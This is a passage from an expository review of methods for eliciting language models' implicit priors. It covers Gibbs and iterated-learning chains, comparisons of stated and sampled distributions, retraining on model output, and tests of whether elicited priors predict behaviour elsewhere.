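Zhu and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods, in which each question depends on the previous answer, do much better than the other two. The table supports this for pairwise choice, which came closest to people on four of the six objects, but hardly for Gibbs sampling, whose average is within 0.01 of direct prompting's. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far GPT-4's most common colour was from people's. The average distance was 4.8 for pairwise choice, 5.0 for yes-or-no judgments, 6.6 for Gibbs sampling and 7.2 for direct prompting, so Gibbs sampling did worse than yes-or-no judgments, which aren't adaptive.

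All 24 distances lie between 0.80 and 1, which would suggest almost total disagreement with people, but they are this high partly because the grid is fine. Each cell covers 20 points of hue and 10 each of saturation and lightness, so a yellow with a lightness of 49 and a nearly identical one with a lightness of 51 can fall in different cells and count as completely different. Small samples also raise the distances. Two sets of 500 independent draws from the same distribution would be about 0.03 apart if the distribution were spread evenly over 50 cells, but 0.40 apart if it were spread evenly over 500. Successive colours in a pairwise chain also resemble each other, so 500 of them cover fewer cells than 500 independent draws would.

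The human data aren't a neutral standard either. In each round, Harrison and colleagues averaged five people's settings and passed on the result. If five people set a slider independently, the standard deviation of their average is only 45% of one person's. Comparison with the human data therefore favours any method that gives narrow distributions, whether or not GPT-4's own distribution is narrow.

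The study also compares each of the four methods only with people, so it doesn't show whether the methods agree with one another. Two methods that are both 0.95 away from people could give identical colours or completely different ones. One could find out from the existing samples by computing the distance between each pair of methods on a coarser grid.

### Draws from a known distribution

Choi and colleagues avoided the need for human data by naming the distribution in the prompt. They compared three ways to get 256 random numbers from Llama-3.1-8B. The named distribution was either uniform over the whole numbers 0 to 99 or normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Independent sampling used 256 prompts, each asking for one number. Batch sampling used one prompt for all 256. Gibbs sampling kept a set of 16 numbers and repeatedly showed the model 12 of them and asked for another four.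 After 100 rounds of warm-up, the program recorded the whole set every eight rounds, so a run took 228 prompts. Choi and colleagues ran each method 25 times.

With the base model, the Gibbs draws came closer to the target than the independent draws for both the normal and uniform distributions. Batch draws were strongly correlated within each list, more so than the Gibbs draws. A larger base model, OLMo-3 32B, showed the same pattern. So did a binomial target on Llama, though the benefit of Gibbs sampling was less clear for a distribution with two peaks. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama, all three methods were biased.

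The disagreement between independent and Gibbs draws can't be the harmless kind. Once the prompt has named the distribution, the 12 numbers shown give no information about the other four, so a consistent model would draw the same way with or without them. Llama's draws changed a great deal, so its answers to the two kinds of prompt don't fit one joint distribution. Because the target is known, we can also tell that the Gibbs draws were better here, but the reason is less clear. Seeing a dozen varied numbers may pull the model away from its favourites, much as a random number in the prompt helped the models that Gu and colleagues tested. If so, a lifespan chain may benefit much less, because its prompts contain only one number.

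Choi and colleagues also tested the tuned models with pairwise choice and with a version that frames the choice as a bet. The computer picks a random price, say $72.49, for a bet that pays $100 if the new number is more plausible than the current one. If the model buys the bet whenever its confidence exceeds the price as a percentage of $100, its choices follow the Barker rule, and the random price means the model never has to randomise. Llama seemed to take bets at random. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that reasoned first came much closer to the normal distribution.

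The bet is awkward if taken literally, though. Under a standard normal distribution, 0.39 is certainly more plausible than −1.82, so a model that took the question literally would pay any price below $100 to move from −1.82 to 0.39. It would never move the other way, so the chain would move toward zero and stay nearby.

### Priors that models state and priors that they use

Medical researchers often use linear models, which predict an outcome by multiplying each feature of a patient by a weight and adding up the results. In *AutoElicit* (2025), Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi ask a language model for a prior over those weights. One task is to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. For each feature, such as how often someone wakes at night, the language model estimates the weight's mean and standard deviation. Capstick and colleagues repeat this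 with 100 wordings of the task and combine the resulting bell curves into one distribution.

They also tried to estimate the prior the language model uses when it makes predictions itself. They told it to behave as a linear model, showed it no real patients, and asked for predictions about 25 invented patients with random feature values. They then fitted a linear model to those 25 predictions to get one set of weights. Doing this five times for each of the 100 wordings gave 500 sets, and they used the distribution of these sets as their estimate of the prior.

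If GPT-3.5 Turbo had one prior, the two distributions should match. Capstick and colleagues compared them with the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

| Task | Energy statistic |
|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.38 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |

For scale, two bell curves of equal width score 0.19 when their centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.46 when they are two apart. The mismatches aren't small, though this comparison is only a rough guide because the real distributions cover several weights at once and can differ in width as well as position.

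Capstick and colleagues offer two explanations. The stated prior may misrepresent what the model has learned, or the model may fail to use what it has learned when it predicts. They favour the second explanation because the weights behind the predictions often cluster around zero, as if the features had little effect on the outcome.

Part of the gap could come from the procedure. If the model is uncertain about a weight but always predicts with its best guess, the stated prior will include that uncertainty, while the fitted weights will vary only with the wording and the invented patients. A temperature of 0.1, which Capstick and colleagues used throughout, pushes a model towards this behaviour. Poor arithmetic may be another problem. When the prompt gave a formula, y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, GPT-3.5 Turbo still predicted poorly and tended to avoid negative numbers. If a model can't apply weights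 given in the prompt, its predictions may not reflect its own weights either. A linear model did fit the predictions well on the medical tasks, but predictions that barely change from patient to patient are also easy to fit.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared GPT-4o's stated distributions with its repeated answers. They measured how far each was from a target by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. It's 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They gave GPT-4o a simple distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one random draw per call. Over eight versions of the prompt, the average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked GPT-4o to write out the distribution,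 the distance was 0.03, but the distribution was already in the prompt, so the model could have gotten this right by copying.

Their test with opinion surveys is more relevant to priors, because the model has to supply the distribution. For 100 questions from American surveys, GPT-4o either stated the distribution of the public's answers in one call or answered as 100 different people described by age, income, party and so on. The stated distributions were 0.22 away from the real results on average, and the pooled answers were 0.46 away. In a smaller test, GPT-4o answered each question 50 times as the same person, and it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs.

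Jang and colleagues also compared the two methods directly in two open models, which the colour study did not do. The pooled answers were 0.51 away from the model's own stated distribution in Qwen3-8B and 0.56 away in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description from call to call reduced these distances to 0.29 and 0.38, or by about 43% and 32%. A chain could similarly choose among several wordings at random in each round, but if the wordings evoke different priors, it would settle on a compromise that matches none of them.

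Asking a model to state a distribution isn't always more accurate than sampling from it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. For five common families of distribution, the model correctly named the family and parameters given in the prompt at least 90% of the time. But when it wrote out the probability of each outcome for unfamiliar distributions, the median distance from the target was 0.71, about as bad as for its draws. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares both methods on nine tasks about the distribution of human behaviour. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution, but models trained on behavioural data tended to do better when they simulated individual answers. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on simulated answers and last on stated distributions.

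Most of these studies judge a method by how well it matches people, which is the right standard for predicting a survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated distributions because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found them the most accurate. But the standard is wrong for finding a model's prior, because a model could reproduce published survey results perfectly without using them in any other answer.

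### Finding the end of a chain without running it

The coin task has only 11 possible prompts, so an experimenter who can see a model's output probabilities, as with open-weight models, can calculate where its chains would settle in five steps.

1. Give the model every possible piece of evidence, from 0 to 10 heads in ten flips, and read the probability q(h | k) of each reply h from 0 to 100 after k heads. If a reply takes several tokens, multiply their probabilities.
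2. For each reply, use the binomial formula to calculate p(k′ | h), the probability that the next ten flips contain k′ heads.
3. Combine the two into the probability of moving from one number of heads to the next:

   K(k → k′) = Σ_h q(h | k) × p(k′ | h)

The 11 × 11 numbers K(k → k′) form the chain's transition matrix. The shares π(k) that another round would leave unchanged add up to 1 and satisfy π(k′) = Σ_k π(k) × K(k → k′) for every k′. Averaging the replies q(h | k) using those shares gives the final distribution of answers, Σ_k π(k) × q(h | k).

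Suppose each round has one flip, and the model's answers average 70 heads in 100 after a head and 20 after a tail. If s is the share of settled chains whose latest flip was a head, then s = 0.7s + 0.2(1 − s), so s = 0.4 and the answers average 40. Because 0.7 and 0.2 differ by 0.5, each round halves the remaining distance between the chains' average answer and 40. With more flips per round, the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value determines the speed of convergence.

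The experimenter no longer has to worry about sampling noise or stopping the chains too early. Arabi and colleagues carried out a version of the first step for 27 distributions with at most 12 outcomes. They read the small Qwen model's exact probabilities and found a median distance of 0.37 from the target, so sampling did not cause the error. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Training the model to match stated distributions cut the median distance to 0.09, but a chain run on the trained model would describe that model and not the original.

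An exact solution can also be misleading. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering tails after it sees heads, and a three-in-a-million chance of answering heads after it sees tails. The equations imply that 75% of chains will be at heads once they settle, but a chain would need about 173,000 rounds to get halfway from its starting point to that distribution. The 75% depends only on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, and that ratio may mean nothing to anyone who uses the model. Checking the eigenvalues as well as the solution would reveal this problem.

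The method is practical only for small problems. Zhu and Griffiths' causal task has 17 × 17 = 289 possible pairs of counts, which is manageable. The Trust Game prompts of Yan and colleagues show five exchanges, and the possible repayments combine in 394,240 ways. Choi and colleagues note that the calculation for their kind of chain involves every possible combination of values. Their 16 numbers from 0 to 99 have 10³² combinations, so running the chain is the only practical choice.

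Other methods can also use the model's replies to the 11 coin prompts. An experimenter could find the single prior whose posteriors best fit all 11, then compare it with the distribution the chain settles on. The two will be identical if the model is a Bayesian sampler with the assumed likelihood. If they differ, no single prior explains the answers.

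## Whether the prior predicts what the model does elsewhere

A prior from a chain might predict the model's answers to questions outside the chain, and it might be correct about the world, but these are separate claims. People overestimate how long Pharaohs reigned, so an accurate measurement of people's prior would predict their answers well but mislead anyone who used it to study ancient Egypt.

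### New causal judgments from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths used the task about genes and proteins to test whether the prior predicts GPT-4's behavior elsewhere. In the chains, the groups of exposed and unexposed DNA fragments always had 16 members each, but in this test each group had 8, 16 or 32. For each group size they used nine evenly spaced counts of active fragments, such as 0, 4, 8 and up to 32 for a group of 32. If they paired every count in one group with every count in the other, GPT-4 saw 27 × 27 = 729 prompts for proteins that activate genes and as many for proteins that suppress them.

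They then calculated how a Bayesian would answer each prompt under three priors. Two were the uniform and sparse-and-strong priors, neither of which Yeung and Griffiths' chains had supported in people. For an activating protein of strength w1 and a background of strength w0, the sparse-and-strong prior is

p(w0, w1) ∝ e^(−α(w0 + 1 − w1)) + e^(−α(1 − w0 + w1))

Zhu and Griffiths set α to 5, a value that earlier researchers had estimated from human data. With this value, a protein of strength 1 and a background of strength 0 are about 74 times as probable as a protein and a background that both have strength 0.5. The third prior came from GPT-4's chains. For each prior, they calculated the posterior on a grid of 101 × 101 pairs of strengths and compared its mean with GPT-4's answer.

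| Protein | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse-and-strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the gene | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Activates the gene | Root-mean-square error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Suppresses the gene | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Suppresses the gene | Root-mean-square error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The table gives only modest support to Zhu and Griffiths' conclusion that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. For activating proteins, the prior from the chains improved on the uniform prior by 0.01 in correlation and by two fragments in 100 in typical error, and they report no confidence intervals. For suppressing proteins, the correlation rose by 0.07, but the error was slightly larger than with the uniform prior. This can happen because the correlation would stay the same if, for example, every prediction were ten fragments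 too high. The prior from the chains therefore seems to rank GPT-4's judgments about suppression better than the uniform prior does, but to get their level or spread wrong.

The sparse-and-strong prior is a weak baseline because its α came from people rather than GPT-4. Setting α to 0 gives the uniform prior, so the best α for GPT-4 would do at least as well as the uniform prior on the measure used to choose it.

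The margins may be small because most of the prompts contain enough data to outweigh any reasonable prior. In an estimate of the background strength from the unexposed fragments alone, a uniform prior counts for as much as two extra fragments, which is 20% of the total weight with 8 fragments and 6% with 32. The prior matters much more when the data contain little information about the protein, as when all 8 fragments are active in both groups. The background could explain that result by itself, so the protein might be strong or useless. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would predict that the protein activates 55 of 100 inactive genes, while one who expects about 80 regardless of the background would predict more than 80. Every unexposed fragment is active in about one prompt in nine. Reporting the results for those prompts separately would show much more clearly which prior GPT-4 uses.

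The test also compares each of GPT-4's answers with the posterior mean, whereas the chain requires each answer to be a random draw from the posterior. The mean predicts the average of many draws, but a single draw typically differs from it by the posterior's standard deviation. For the background strength, this is 15 fragments in 100 when 4 of 8 unexposed fragments are active and the prior is uniform. Some of the errors in the table could therefore come from the randomness that the chain requires, or they could mean that none of the three priors describes GPT-4. Asking each question 50 times would help distinguish these explanations, since one could compare the average answer with the posterior mean and the spread with the posterior standard deviation.

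The test used the same cover story and questions as the chains and changed only the numbers. In the conference version, Zhu and Griffiths write that the priors effectively predict GPT-4's responses to "related prompts", which is fair if "related" means the same questions with different numbers.

The comparison would have been more informative with two more alternatives. The first is the prior that people's chains produce. *Estimating human priors on causal strength* had already used human chains to find such a prior and compared how well it and other priors predicted people's judgments. If it predicted GPT-4's answers as well as the prior from GPT-4's own chains did, the new chains would have added little. The second is a responder with no prior, which estimates the protein's strength directly from the observed proportions. Given Cui and Yu's objection to the coin chains, this alternative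 is the most important to rule out.

### Whether the chains extract useful knowledge

Choi and colleagues tested whether chains get more knowledge out of a model than a single pass of generation does. In one application, the model labels claims as true or false. The claims come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where each claim is a worked solution. The researchers used 256 questions from each set, with four claims per question.

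The chain handles 64 claims at a time. A program hides one claim's label, shows the model that claim along with the other 63 and their current labels, and draws a new label. After 640 redraws, it starts recording the full set of labels every 64 redraws until it has 25 sets. Each claim's final label is the majority label across those sets. The single-pass method labels the same 64 claims one at a time in random order, with the earlier labels visible. It also takes a majority vote over 25 passes.

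| Base model and claims | Each claim alone | Single pass | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 53.3% | 79.2% | 88.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 70.6% | 77.6% |
| OLMo-3 32B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

In a single pass, the model labels the first claim before seeing any others, and a mistake there stays in the prompt for all the later claims. The chain can go back and correct it. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference. On the maths claims, 100 single passes with Llama took 27 minutes and reached 79.9%, while a shorter version of the chain took 18 minutes and reached 88.0%. The gains were smaller in models tuned to follow instructions, at 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and zero in the fourth, where OLMo scored 92.2% with either method.

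These results show that the chain's labels are more often correct, but not that they match what the model would say elsewhere. If a model held many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, a chain that recovered its beliefs faithfully would score badly. Taking the majority label also discards most of the distribution, because a claim labeled true in 13 of 25 copies counts the same as one labeled true in all 25.

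The other application uses the chain's samples as a prior in a statistical analysis. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, for instance whether a tuberculosis patient's age affects the outcome of treatment. When there are few records, many diagrams fit them about equally well. Choi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a description of the variables and had it invent 200 records by repeatedly redrawing one or two features given the rest. They combined these with 100 records drawn from a published network:

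P(G | D, D_LLM) ∝ P₀(G) × P(D_LLM | G)^γ × P(D | G)

Here G is a diagram, P₀ assigns every diagram the same probability, D is the set of 100 records, and D_LLM is the set of invented records. The exponent γ sets how much the invented records count. When γ is 0.5, 200 invented records count as much as 100 records in D.

Choi and colleagues tried this on four published networks with between 5 and 15 variables. The records from the chains consistently led to diagrams closer to the published ones than the 100 records did alone. Single-pass records from the tuned version of Llama sometimes failed to help, for example on the tuberculosis network. But some of the benefit is available without a chain, since single-pass records from the base model reduced the average number of arrows to add, remove or reverse from 3.3 to 2.9 on a network called "knowledge".

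Giving the invented records too much weight made the results worse. With γ at 1, both methods identified arrows less accurately on three of the four networks than when no invented records were used. Llama's records contain real information about how these variables are related, but also enough mistakes to do harm when weighted too heavily. They also depend on a good description of the variables. Choi and colleagues chose networks that came with one, and report that the method failed on another that didn't.

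A prior that improves a statistician's analysis may not be one the model itself uses. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated priors differed from those implied by its predictions.

### Retraining a model on its own output

Prompt chains might also predict what happens when developers train models on model-written text. Both processes feed a model's output back to it, so the same theorem could apply to both.

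*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports experiments that retrained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Using a fresh copy each time matches the theory, in which every learner starts with the same prior. Some runs started from ordinary text and others from text without irregular forms, generated by an artificial grammar.

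The main measure was the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical structure. It is high when a language expresses similar meanings in similar ways. With LLaMA-2, this correlation changed as follows.

| Starting text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificial grammar | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

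The paper describes the similar final scores as consistent with convergence to the prior from any starting point. The gap between the two rows does shrink much as the theory predicts, from 0.11 to 0.07 to 0.02, which fits a loss of about 15% per generation. But the scores in both kinds of run were still changing when the experiment ended. In the runs that started from ordinary text, the score fell from 0.38 at generation 7 to 0.31 at generation 10, or about 0.02 per generation. A single score also gives little information about a distribution over texts, because very different texts can have the same score.

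Even a settled score might not describe the prior. The researchers sampled text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, those that make up the last 5% of the probability, so each generation favoured common forms more than the model's own probabilities did. Filtering also affected the final score, which was 0.48 when the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and coherence, and 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. A prompt chain without a similar filter can't predict what will happen when a developer selects training text for quality.

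Some of the changes in retraining would happen without any prior. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses simple models that learn how often each word follows the few before it and then write the next generation's text. If a word has frequency p and the new text has M words, the chance that it doesn't appear is (1 − p)^M. A one-in-a-million word has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million words of text, and in the basic version of the model it then never returns. The same drift takes a coin chain with no prior to all heads or all tails. With unlimited text, Riis finds infinitely many distributions that reproduce themselves exactly, so where the process ends depends on where it began. The loss of rare words is therefore poor evidence of a prior. The shrinking gap between the two starting texts is better evidence, because drift alone gives us no reason to expect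 them to become alike.

No study appears to have run both kinds of chain on the same model, so nobody knows whether one predicts the other. One reason for doubt is that Ren and colleagues' theory of learning from prompts predicts that biases grow steadily, while the scores in the retraining experiment rose and then fell. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also suggests that changing the weights may reorganise a model's language in ways that a prompt can't.

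Irregular verbs would allow a direct comparison between prompt chains and retraining. In the retraining experiment, rare irregular forms such as "wrung" were replaced by forms such as "wringed" by the third generation, while common ones such as "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. A prompt chain could tell the model how many times a writer used "wrung" and "wringed" in ten sentences, and ask how many of the next 100 would use each. Repeating this for 100 irregular verbs would give a prior for each. If the two processes reveal the same biases, the verbs with the strongest prior for the regular form should change first in retraining. The prior would also have to predict the order better than verb frequency does, since frequency is already a good predictor and can be measured without a chain.

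### Predicting choices in another format

A more demanding test would elicit a prior in one format, use it to predict choices in another, and compare its predictions with those of rival priors that the experimenter fixes in advance. Suppose a model's chains settle on lifespans of 60, 80 and 100 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The experimenter then offers the model a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if a 70-year-old man reaches 90, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with 35 red balls out of 100 is red. Under the prior from the chains, the man has a 29% chance of reaching 90, so the model should choose the urn. Under a prior that treats the three lifespans as equally likely, he has a 44% chance, so the model should bet on the man. The two priors predict different choices for any number of red balls from 30 to 43. Since both bets pay the same, the model's attitude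 to risk shouldn't affect its choice.

Good alternatives to the prior from the model's chains include the distribution the model states when asked directly, the one in published life tables, and the one from another model's chains. If GPT-4o's choices fit Llama's prior as well as its own, the chains have probably measured something the two models share, such as common knowledge about lifespans.

The experimenter could also ask about newborn boys, whose age gives no information about how long they will live. If the chains predict the model's choices about 70-year-olds but overestimate the lifespans it predicts for newborns, the model probably leaves out the 1/h factor in the assumed likelihood.

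*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this design, although it infers beliefs from ordinary responses instead of chains. It fits a single hidden belief to some of a language model's responses and uses that belief to predict the others, such as the probabilities the language model states from the decisions it makes. It also fits its statistical model to responses under two framings of a problem and tests it on a third, and does the same with subject areas. Less capable language models were much less predictable in this way, so a prior from a chain may also transfer better in more capable ones.

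*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's stated belief is complete, which is to see whether knowing the model's action improves a forecast that already uses the stated belief. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain on many days but takes an umbrella on only some of them. If it rains more often on the umbrella days, the model's choice reflects information that the stated probability left out. An experimenter could run the same test with the probabilities that a chain's prior implies.

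The Trust Game can also test a chain's prior. Suppose GPT-4.1 plays as A and can send $10. Yan and colleagues' chains imply that it should expect $5.40 back if A is neither warm nor competent, and $13.50 if A is both. If GPT-4.1 cared only about money, it should keep the $10 in the first case and send it in the second.

Existing results on trust suggest that a model's prior may predict its behavior elsewhere only moderately well. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares the beliefs models express about trust with how they behave when simulating people. The rank correlation was 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.40 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. When the researchers put slightly altered beliefs in the prompt, the correlations fell to 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. So an experimenter can't assume that a model will act on a prior just because the prompt contains it.

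The result could also depend on whether the model reasons before choosing. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a measure of how far agents' actions depart from their decoded beliefs fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The beliefs also became less certain. Zhu and Griffiths' chains use quick answers, so the priors they elicit might predict quick choices but not choices made after reasoning. Collecting choices with and without reasoning would show whether a failed prediction comes from the new format or from the extra reasoning.
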